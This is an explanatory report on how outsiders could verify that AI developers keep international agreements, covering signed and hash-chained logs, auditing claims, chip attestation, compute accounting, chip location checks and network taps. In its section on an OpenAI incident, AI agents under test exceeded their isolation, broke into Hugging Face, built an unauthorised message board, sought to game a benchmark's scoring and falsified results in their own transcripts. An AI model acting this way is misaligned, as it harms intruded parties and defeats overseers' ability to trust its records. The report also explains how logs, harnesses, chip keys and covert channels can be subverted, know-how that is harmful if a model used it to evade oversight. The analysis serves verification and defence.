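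The strength of this objection depends on the agreement. A system that reliably caught large violations could be good enough if a dangerous run would take thousands of chips several months and other countries would still have time to respond after discovering it. But if a much smaller run would be dangerous, or the results could spread before anyone discovered the run, the verifier would need far more complete records than New START provided.

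## Company logs: what signed records prove and what they leave out

Someone investigating an AI company will usually ask for its logs first. Hashes and signatures help show whether a log has been altered, but not whether it is complete, and completeness matters more to a verifier looking for a single secret training run.

### Chained hashes and outside checkpoints

In a hash-chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an AI agent handles a client's file, and the company's software records this in four entries. The last hash then depends on all four. That evening, the company sends the last hash to the verifier. Engineers call this a checkpoint.

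| Entry | Honest log | Third entry changed later | Third entry never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 Agent opens the file | a3f1 | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 10:05 Agent emails it to the client's lawyer | 5c08 | 5c08 | 5c08 |
| 10:09 Agent emails it to a journalist | d27e | 4e60 | no entry |
| 10:15 Agent closes the file | 91b4 | 0bd9 | 7a12 |
| Checkpoint the verifier holds | 91b4 | 91b4 | 7a12 |

A week later, the company changes the third entry to name the lawyer instead of the journalist. The third hash becomes 4e60, which changes the fourth to 0bd9. When the verifier recomputes the chain, the result doesn't match the checkpoint. Without a checkpoint, the company could have recalculated the hashes from the third entry onward and handed over a chain that looked intact.

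Now suppose the software never wrote the third entry. The chain has three entries and ends in 7a12, which matches the checkpoint the company sent, so every check passes. Numbering the entries would not help, because the software would number the three it wrote from one to three. When test-ban stations stopped sending data in 2019, the gaps were obvious because the center in Vienna expected data from them regularly. A missing log entry leaves no such gap, because nobody knows in advance how many emails an agent will send.

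For long logs, engineers usually arrange the hashes in a tree. They hash the entries, then hash those hashes in pairs, and continue until one hash, the root, remains. A verifier who holds the root can check a single entry in a log of a million with about 20 other hashes. With the roots from two days, the verifier can also confirm that the later log contains everything in the earlier one. Such a log is called append-only because the company can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without the verifier noticing. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to expose fraudulent website certificates.

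*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it unnoticed. An agent's own account of its actions gets a 0. Logs that the company controls get a 1, because the agent can't alter them but the company can. Logs with outside checkpoints get a 2. A 3 requires protection against false entries from the start, for example through hardware attestation.

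Even the top grade doesn't measure how much a record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification tools that monitored 3,413 public web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, its software had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a reading is correct, but it is evidence only about the first eight megabytes. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include a statement of whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what was left out. That would help with honest mistakes, but a dishonest company could falsify the statement.

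### What a claim has to specify

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. But the law does not say which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts a method from financial auditing to fill this gap. Before anyone looks at the evidence, a claim must specify four things:

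- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to settle it, and who writes them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

A claim that every action complied with a policy is *contradicted* if the records establish a single violation. It is *supported* only if there is evidence that the records captured every action and that each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

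Zhao's worked example is an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents. The firm says "a person approves every external email". Zhao makes this claim checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For the narrowed claim to hold, a signed-in person must have approved a permission before each email was sent, and the permission must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment. Three systems keep relevant records: the agent's log, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that all external email passes through.

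For one email, the three records agree. The server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the same recipient four seconds later. For another email, sent to a press address on March 6, the agent's log records that somebody confirmed it in the chat window, but the server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month. The confirmation doesn't substitute for the permission, because the policy requires one from the server and the agent's own software wrote the confirmation.

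A third email also has no recorded permission, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The lost log may have contained the permission, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.

In the last case, the agent's log is chained and signed, passes every check, and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software didn't log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't reach a verdict on that email until another record shows who sent it. Without the gateway's record, the auditor would not have known the email existed.

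### Why signatures can't prove that nothing is missing

Zhao proves that this problem affects every log a company keeps about itself. For example, the agent might have sent two emails in March, both with permission, or it might have sent those two and a third without permission, which it left out of its log.

The log and its signatures, hashes and checkpoints are identical in both versions, so an auditor who sees nothing else must give the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Stronger signatures or more frequent checkpoints would not help, because the company computes them from the same entries. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have looked different if the agent had sent the third email.

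The proof assumes that the company may omit actions but never invents them, and that independent records are accurate and beyond the company's control. The first assumption makes the result stronger, since a company that could also invent entries would be even harder to check.

This second assumption is a problem for verification by an outside inspector. In Zhao's example, the audit covers the agent and the team that runs it, while other departments of the same firm run the gateway and the permission server. Those departments' records are a good check on a faulty agent or a careless team, but a verifier who distrusts the firm's management would have to treat all three records as the firm's own.

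### Twenty-eight false records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the software that writes the log falsifies it. That software is the harness, the program that runs an AI agent. It passes messages between the model and the computer the model works on, and records what happened. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined, only the harness wrote that record.

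Researchers gave aider, a coding tool, a hash chain over its own log and then made it write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left the model's reply out of the log, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

A separate process outside the harness kept a ledger of every message to and from the model, every program that started on the computer and every file that changed. The researchers compared this ledger with the harness's record and found all 28 falsehoods. They counted anything in the ledger but not in the record as an omission, and anything in the record but not in the ledger as a fabrication or a rewrite.

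This test was easy because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for the comparison before the records existed and used a model from a different company. They found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test on 115 altered records in five formats, the comparison found 109 of the alterations, but it also flagged 37 of the 115 originals until the researchers exempted more harmless differences.

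The ledger also showed that a log can be incomplete even when everyone is honest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one command at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, SWE-agent's records were missing commands in 19 of 28 runs.

Reading a log closely is a poor substitute for having a second record. When Dai and colleagues asked AI models to judge whether records had been altered, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

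The ledger needs to cover the computer as well as the model. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the ledger of messages recorded a pass. The ledger of programs recorded the test's exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

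Whoever runs the ledger could still rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model vendor's stored copies of 708 messages to and from the model, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. That check works for a company that uses someone else's model, but an AI developer testing its own model is also the vendor, so it would control both copies.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents

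In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail how outsiders tried to reconstruct the incident from OpenAI's records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

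They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. OpenAI gave them transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The agents had built the board on Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages, by writing messages as folder names.

METR received about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, all selected by OpenAI by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether the selection was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

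OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR sampled 100 new messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and believed six more came from agents in the set. If agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages, there would have been only about a 4% chance of finding one or none of their messages in a sample of 100. METR therefore had good grounds to conclude that its set included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

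The test worked because two records described the same events. But OpenAI had supplied both, and an agent that never used the board would not have appeared in either. METR found some messages agents had exchanged outside the board, and thought these were a small minority.

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for clues about how ExploitGym was scored, so they could trick the scoring system.

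The agents had also falsified results in at least 96 of their own transcripts, or about 7%. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Signing the transcripts would not have prevented the tampering, because the agents falsified the results before OpenAI's software logged them.

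METR had only OpenAI's word on some points. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted. If it had regularly deposited hashes of them with an outsider, METR could have confirmed that nobody had edited them afterward. OpenAI also attested that METR was missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6, when the company moved to a new copy of Artifactory and, by its account, erased an earlier message board. OpenAI's technical report says the company preserved the old server's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist.

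METR listed other limits. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, which left out earlier message boards and a July 19 break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company could also redact anything non-public from the report, though METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

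### How two companies' records matched

Hugging Face discovered the break-in through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own.

According to OpenAI's report, a security tool detected unusual activity on the company's research systems on July 19. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same third-party account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the exchange about the credentials as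 the moment OpenAI found out it was responsible.

These matches are stronger evidence than anything in OpenAI's logs alone. Hugging Face had collected its records before it knew whose agents they described, and OpenAI could not have edited them. METR made less use of outside records. Its transcripts matched Hugging Face's statement that it had cut off the agents on July 13, but METR relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

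### Who else keeps records

The agents' earlier activity left far fewer traces outside OpenAI. On May 12, one agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a file. By June 26, agents had gained administrator access to the server. An alarm on June 27 led staff to the ExploitGym test and the message board, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI ran the server itself, so Artifactory's maker had no routine record of these events. The public knows about them because OpenAI chose to disclose them.

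Some of the agents' activity in May reached outside systems. On May 26, agents used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, whose servers presumably logged the request. But such an entry is of little use until someone has a reason to connect it with an AI company. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was related to the July break-in.

A victim's records help only when an agent's actions reach the victim and the victim notices. Customers can keep copies of what they sent to a model and what came back, and compare them with the developer's log. If the developer claimed that its log of customer requests was complete, a few hundred customers could each check whether their requests were in it, but they could not check anything the developer did for itself.

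A cloud company's usage records could show that a developer understated its computing use, but they usually don't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Some cloud companies also invest in the developers they serve, so a verifier might not consider them fully independent. Network operators can see when data left a building, how much left and where it went, but encryption hides the contents. Traffic between machines in the same data center never reaches the operators' networks.

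A developer that owns its data center can train a model it never releases, run a safety test and discard a bad result, or let its staff use a model that no outsider has examined, all without creating any of these records. If it claims that it did none of these things, its signed logs can contradict the claim but can't support it, because the developer could have done them without logging them.

Zhao recommends naming a second writer to record every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. To record activity inside a data center, the second writer would need equipment there. Storage would not be much of an obstacle, since Dai and colleagues' ledger needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. A developer would worry more about the contents, because a full copy would include customers' conversations and unreleased research. Zhao proposes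 that the second writer keep only the details needed to reach a verdict, with limits on who can see them and for how long.

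## AI chips that report on their own use

AI chips could themselves keep a second record of what happens inside a data center. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with hardware that can sign statements about the software the chips are running. Baker and colleagues think chips could give a verifier the clearest view of any method, because with other equipment the verifier has to infer from the outside what a chip is doing. But the developer owns the chips, so a verifier has to decide how far to trust the statements they sign.

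### Attestation step by step

*Attestation* is a signed statement that a chip produces about its hardware and the software it is running. A verifier might use it to check whether a chip in a developer's data center is a genuine H100 with unmodified system software.

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret key in the chip, in a place designed to prevent anyone from reading it. The maker also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of that model.
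2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip stores the hashes where later software can't overwrite them.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the hashes and some of its settings.
4. The verifier uses the maker's public key to check the certificate and the chip's public key to check the report. It then compares the hashes with the maker's list for approved software.

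The random number stops the host from resending an old report. Many chips also have secure boot, which starts only system software that the maker has approved.

If every check passes, the verifier knows that a chip holding a specific key started specific software with specific settings, but not what the chip has done since. Chips used to answer customers' questions and chips used to train a secret model can run the same system software and produce the same report. Each report also covers only the chip that signed it, and the verifier has to know to request it.

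Baker and colleagues want the system software to sign a certificate for each job, which could state that particular code and data produced a particular model. A limited open-source version already exists. But a host could delete a certificate, or switch the feature off before starting a job it wanted to hide. To prevent this, secure boot would have to be permanently on, and the approved software would have to issue a certificate for everything the chip ran. The host could still disguise a model or its training data as something else, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

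### Confidential computing

Attestation is also part of confidential computing, in which hardware hides a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. A hospital could send encrypted patient records to a rented server and release the key only after an attestation confirmed which program would read them. Similarly, a developer could give its secret job records to a program that both it and the verifier had inspected. The verifier would receive only the program's answer and a signature confirming which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing for safety tests of AI models.

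The largest models make this harder because they need many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 13 chips. Training it would take thousands. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) said that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread across several chips. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this, and Amazon was working on network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. A verifier would still have to combine reports from every chip in a training run and confirm that none was missing.

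Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who worry about a dishonest employee or an intruder. In verification, the party that might cheat is the developer, which may own the building and can take a chip to a laboratory.

### Receipts from a separate processor

In a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and colleagues propose a design with stronger protection, called Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or flexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a protected enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor". Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work.

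A receipt might record that one chip did 10²¹ operations on a certain training run in June. The guarantee processors on thousands of chips could then authenticate one another's receipts, add up the operations and release only a conclusion, such as "this model took fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train". The verifier would not learn the exact total or anything about the model's design.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret key, and the chip could no longer sign receipts. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues want this circuit to be independent of the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

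The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as by stopping an unlicensed training run that exceeds an agreed size. It could block the chip unless the owner installed an update every three months or so. Whoever controlled the updates would have great power over other countries' AI industries, so Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to sign each update. If governments left enforcement out, the processor would only supply evidence.

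Even a perfect guarantee processor could not determine what people did with the results of a chip's computation. For example, a model that searches software for security flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them.

Hardware that counts a chip's operations for governance purposes still needs research and development, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the software that controls the chip can access them. Ansari considers these counters good enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies but prefers enclosed processors where more is at stake. Nobody has published an estimate of how much those processors would slow the chips down.

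Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that reports on its own use, and another four years to get it into enough data centers. If they started in early 2027, they would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) were more hopeful about one version, which they thought engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

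### Compute accounting

Once a verifier can confirm what the chips did, through trustworthy receipts or some other means, it can look for work that the developer left out. *Compute accounting* means comparing all the chip-hours a developer could have used with the work it declares. For example, a developer with 20,000 chips available for a 30-day month (720 hours) has 14.4 million chip-hours. If it declares 13.9 million and the verifier confirms them all, 500,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for.

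| | Chip-hours | Operations at 4 × 10¹⁴ per second |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 14.4 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Declared and confirmed | 13.9 million | 2.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Unexplained | 0.5 million | 7 × 10²³ |

The last figure is 500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, assuming that an H100 reaches 40% of its peak rate. The gap is only 3.5% of the total. An honest developer could easily leave a gap this large, because chips sit idle between jobs and break down.

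The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times the computation possible in one month's unexplained hours. To hide an entire training run of that size, a developer would need about 14 months of such hours at one data center, or one month at 14 such data centers that shared the work. Scher and Thiergart warn that verifiers may have to monitor fairly small data centers because of training methods that spread a run over many sites.

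The gap matters more if an agreement also covers changes to existing models. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, 7 × 10²³ operations would train a model with 450 billion active parameters on about 270 billion more tokens. That is only 1% of the text in Nesov's revised estimate for Opus 4, but teaching a finished model a dangerous skill or removing its safeguards could take far fewer tokens than that.

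A cheating developer would probably keep its secret work out of the unexplained row, for example by declaring a real job and exaggerating how long it took. If 10% of the declared hours were padding, the padding could hide 1.39 million chip-hours of secret work, nearly three times the visible gap. Confirming that a declared job happened would not reveal this, so Baker and colleagues want verifiers to also estimate how fast each job should run and question any that seem unnecessarily slow.

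### Counting the chips

The chip count must come from a source other than the chips' own reports. If the developer had 22,000 chips and 2,000 of them never reported, the table would look the same, but the developer would have another 1.44 million chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors could count the chips in a known data center and install cameras to watch for any that leave. Few companies can make advanced chips, so Scher and Thiergart propose finding chips elsewhere by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. A verifier could then compare the number of chips sold to a developer with the number in its buildings.

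Some chips go missing after they leave the factory. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. That would be enough for 22 data centers of the size in the example. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the smuggling schemes that investigators have found.

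### Who has to be trusted

To rely on a chip's reports, the verifier has to trust the chipmaker. A dishonest maker could sign a certificate for a key stored on an ordinary computer, which could then pass as a genuine chip and report anything. The maker could also approve system software that hides certain jobs. A regulator might reasonably trust Nvidia to help check one of its customers. But Google designs its own AI chips, so a regulator checking Google would be relying on certificates from the company under inspection.

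In a treaty between rival states, each side would also have to worry about the chip maker's government. China would have little reason to accept a certificate from an American company that the US government could secretly order to cooperate, and the United States would have the same concern about Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could take over the maker's power to approve system software. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs, monitoring the factories and taking sample chips apart, though no method can prove that a complex chip is free of hidden features.

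The chip's signing key must also stay secret. Anyone who copied it out of the chip could sign false reports that passed every check. The owner has the best opportunity to do this because it has the chip for years and can work on it in private. Researchers with physical access have broken protections of this kind. Makers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data center chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

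### Tamper evidence instead of perfect resistance

Ansari replies that an AI chip's protections, like the IAEA's seals, can be good enough without resisting all tampering, as long as tampering leaves marks and inspectors examine chips at random. Baker and colleagues also accept this combination as a minimum.

Random inspections could catch large violations if tampering always left visible marks. In the example, one chip can do about 10²¹ operations a month, so a developer hiding a run of 10²⁵ operations in a single month would have to falsify the reports of about 9,600 of the 20,000 chips. Ten random inspections would have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the developer spread the run over a year, it would need to alter only about 800 chips. Ten inspections would then have a 34% chance of finding one, and a hundred would have a 98% chance.

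These odds depend on inspectors recognizing the marks, which has proved difficult even with ordinary seals. A developer that exploited a flaw in the chip's software, or a dishonest chipmaker, might leave no marks. Inspectors also need permission to enter. Where they have it, tamper evidence seems a more realistic goal than a chip that no government could break into. In a country that refuses inspections, an enclosure that erases its key would be more useful, because the verifier would at least notice that the chip had stopped signing.

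### Checking where a chip is

American lawmakers mostly want to know whether a chip has been smuggled to China, which is a simpler question than what it is doing. The main technical method is to send the chip a message from a server in a known place and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. The round trip from a server in Singapore could take as little as 3 milliseconds for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km away, but would take at least 38 milliseconds for one in Shanghai, 3,800 km away.

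A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from a policy think tank, called the method much less precise than GPS but difficult to fake. But the method relies on the same secret key as attestation, and Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location, for instance by having another computer near the server send the replies.

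Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who with two colleagues had compared five ways to check a chip's location. They found that only timed messages and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

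The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

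By December 9, the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defense bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). A version that Representative Huizenga offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exports. This could be a timed message, a periodic on-site audit, or a statement from an American company that it still controls the chips. The amendment would not oblige the department to require a location check that needs hardware changes, or a kill switch.

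In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an earlier version of the Act called for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but Huizenga's version of the Act has the same wording. New START avoided this problem with short-notice inspections and a freeze on activity at the inspected base.

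Huizenga's version also exempts chips inside the United States. It might help a verifier learn how many chips had left the country and where they went, but it would not cover an American developer's domestic data centers.

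## Network taps and repeated computation in data centers

A verifier who relies on a chip's own reports has to trust the company that made the chip. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposes monitoring the network cables instead. His 2026 design uses *network taps*, devices that copy or fingerprint the traffic passing through a cable, to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. The verifier later picks a small random share of the work for *re-execution*, in which computers run it again to see whether they get the recorded output.

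Cankaya envisions an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. It might require each side to report every model it trains, get models approved before anyone uses them, and ban uses such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Knowing how many operations a data center performed would help little in checking compliance, so he wants evidence that identifies each computation. He considers the use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to catch. A system that could catch it could also catch the use of an unapproved model or a secret training run.

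A data center's front-end network carries prompts, answers and files. Its back-end networks link the chips and their storage, and carry far more data, much of it intermediate numbers that mean little on their own. Cankaya proposes putting the taps on the front-end network. When chips are answering customers, the monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips, because a group that size can handle each request on its own. A training run might require monitoring the whole cluster as one group.

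### One request from end to end

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarize a contract.

1. The request enters the group of chips through a tapped optical fiber, and the summary leaves the same way. To the tap, both are just part of a stream that also includes other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' logins.
2. The tap hashes the stream a few packets at a time without interpreting it. Say the packets that contain the summary have the hash 6b2e. The tap adds no timestamp, because a rigged tap could hide a message in the last digits. The host and the verifier each note when the hash arrives.
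3. A splitter in the outgoing fiber gives both sides the same hashes. The host recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
4. The host keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it. It also writes a manifest, an index that lists 6b2e as the answer to request 17.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks 6b2e at random and sends its choice into a closed room in the host's building. The host supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entry and the technical details of the computation.
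6. The room contains at least three computers. The host trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each confirms that the data match 6b2e, reassembles the request and the summary, and has the model run again to see whether it produces the same summary. It then checks the work against the agreement's rules.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides at once. When nothing is wrong, it could be just the hash 6b2e.

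The host commits to the traffic before it learns which part the verifier will pick, much as New START's hosts had to declare the warheads on every missile before inspectors chose one. If the host can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If re-execution gives a different summary, the host may have lied about the work or its technical details, or something may have broken. If the computers produce different results, no result leaves the room and the two sides investigate.

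The tap is the second writer that Zhao recommends for company logs. A host could leave a secret job out of its manifest, but any traffic the job sent through the fiber would still produce hashes, and the host would have to explain them if the verifier picked them. The manifest mainly saves effort, because without it the verifier would have to request long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting complete files.

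A computer simple enough for the verifier to trust may be too slow to run a large model. Cankaya would let that computer send the work to a fast commercial AI chip that the verifier does not trust. The computer would withhold the recorded answer from the chip, because a rigged chip could otherwise return that answer without running the model.

In one of Cankaya's examples, 200,000 chips handle 17 billion requests a day. If the verifier checked 3,000 of each day's requests and found nothing wrong, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of that day's requests, or 17 million, broke the rules. Assuming that the check recognizes every violation, a host that made 170,000 illicit requests a day would have a 3% chance of being caught on a single day, 59% over a month and more than 99.9% over a year. A year may be too slow, depending on what the host does with the answers.

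### Doing without a shared chip

In Cankaya's design, the two sides share only simple optical parts, and each has its own way of checking the other's electronics.

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Tap | Verifier | Host receives every hash and recomputes it |
| Signal filter | Host | Verifier's device compares the filtered signal with the original |
| Computers in the closed room | Each side relies on its own | No result leaves unless the computers agree |
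| Fiber splitters and one-way links | Both | Both sides inspect them |

The simplest splitter is two glass fibers with their cores fused together, so that light from one also enters the other. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the design lets them swap out a splitter at any time and take it to a laboratory.

One-way links carry the verifier's choices into the closed room without letting the host's data out. Each link has a laser only at the sending end and a detector only at the receiving end. The host can also put splitters on the link to watch for light traveling in the wrong direction.

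Even when every hash is correct, a rigged tap could send extra information through tiny changes in the timing or wavelength of the light. This would be a physical version of the hidden channel Simmons found in digital signatures. The host therefore passes the light through a filter that converts it to an electrical signal and then back to light with a different laser. The filter can also send the hashes in batches or at random times. The host could use the filter to alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the filtered signal to the verifier's device.

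The verifier's computer in the closed room could still leak information by deliberately giving a wrong result, which would stop the release. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. He may be underestimating the leak. If the computer could spoil any one of 1,000 checks, and the verifier could see which one had failed, that single fault would convey about ten bits.

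### What guards still have to watch

If the host can send data out of the building without using the tapped fibers, the hashes will not cover it. Cankaya's design therefore requires continuous monitoring of

- the people who enter and leave, and the equipment they touch
- the cables of the taps and sensors
- radio signals and sounds from the servers
- the building's outer perimeter.

Inspectors would also make random checks of the optical parts, sensors and seals, and confirm who made each device.

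Blocking every hidden signal would be very difficult, so Cankaya aims to keep hidden signals below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, sending out a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years. The same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second, which is more than enough for one secret conversation with a model but far too little for a service with many users.

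He expects radio and power lines to be the fastest ways to get data out. He recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines, but manufacturers make the best filters in small numbers and mostly by hand.

The closed room needs much tighter security because the verifier's own programmable computer processes model weights and customers' conversations there, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room might hold only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data center.

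Cankaya has not worked out how to install the taps securely or power them. MacArthur and colleagues' problem of last possession arises again because the verifier's tap must stay in the host's building for years. The host can also build a copy of the whole system and practice attacking it in private. Cankaya replies that each attack would have to get past every layer of protection at once.

### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

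These defenses have gaps, but Cankaya argues that they don't have to stop every attack. He relies on a paper by the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. An openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works. A government that wants to appear to honor an agreement has to stay hidden every time, and a single failure exposes it. Cheating does not pay if

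*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught, and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If getting caught would cost a government ten times what it hoped to gain, a detection chance above 10% should be enough. Three independent checks that each catch a violation 30% of the time would together catch it 66% of the time.

The argument works only if the penalty for getting caught outweighs the gain from cheating. If a government expected a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage, it might cheat even if detection were certain, and no tap could deter it. The severity of the penalty also depends on politics. Russia, for example, openly suspended its participation in New START and accepted the consequences. Cankaya adds that penalties have to come soon enough to matter, even though the verifier can check old records at any time.

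On the forum LessWrong, where Cankaya posted the design, one commenter pointed out that the design addresses only human adversaries. An AI model might pursue aims of its own through approved channels. Its traffic would match the hashes, and re-execution would reproduce that traffic exactly, because the model did produce it. The risk of being caught later might also not deter such a model. The software that screens the model's output might detect the problem, but the taps and re-execution would not.

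### Telling a fault from a violation

When a hash does not match, the verifier can't immediately tell whether the host has cheated, a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software has malfunctioned. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but a host can cheat and blame the equipment if the verifier gets used to dismissing them.

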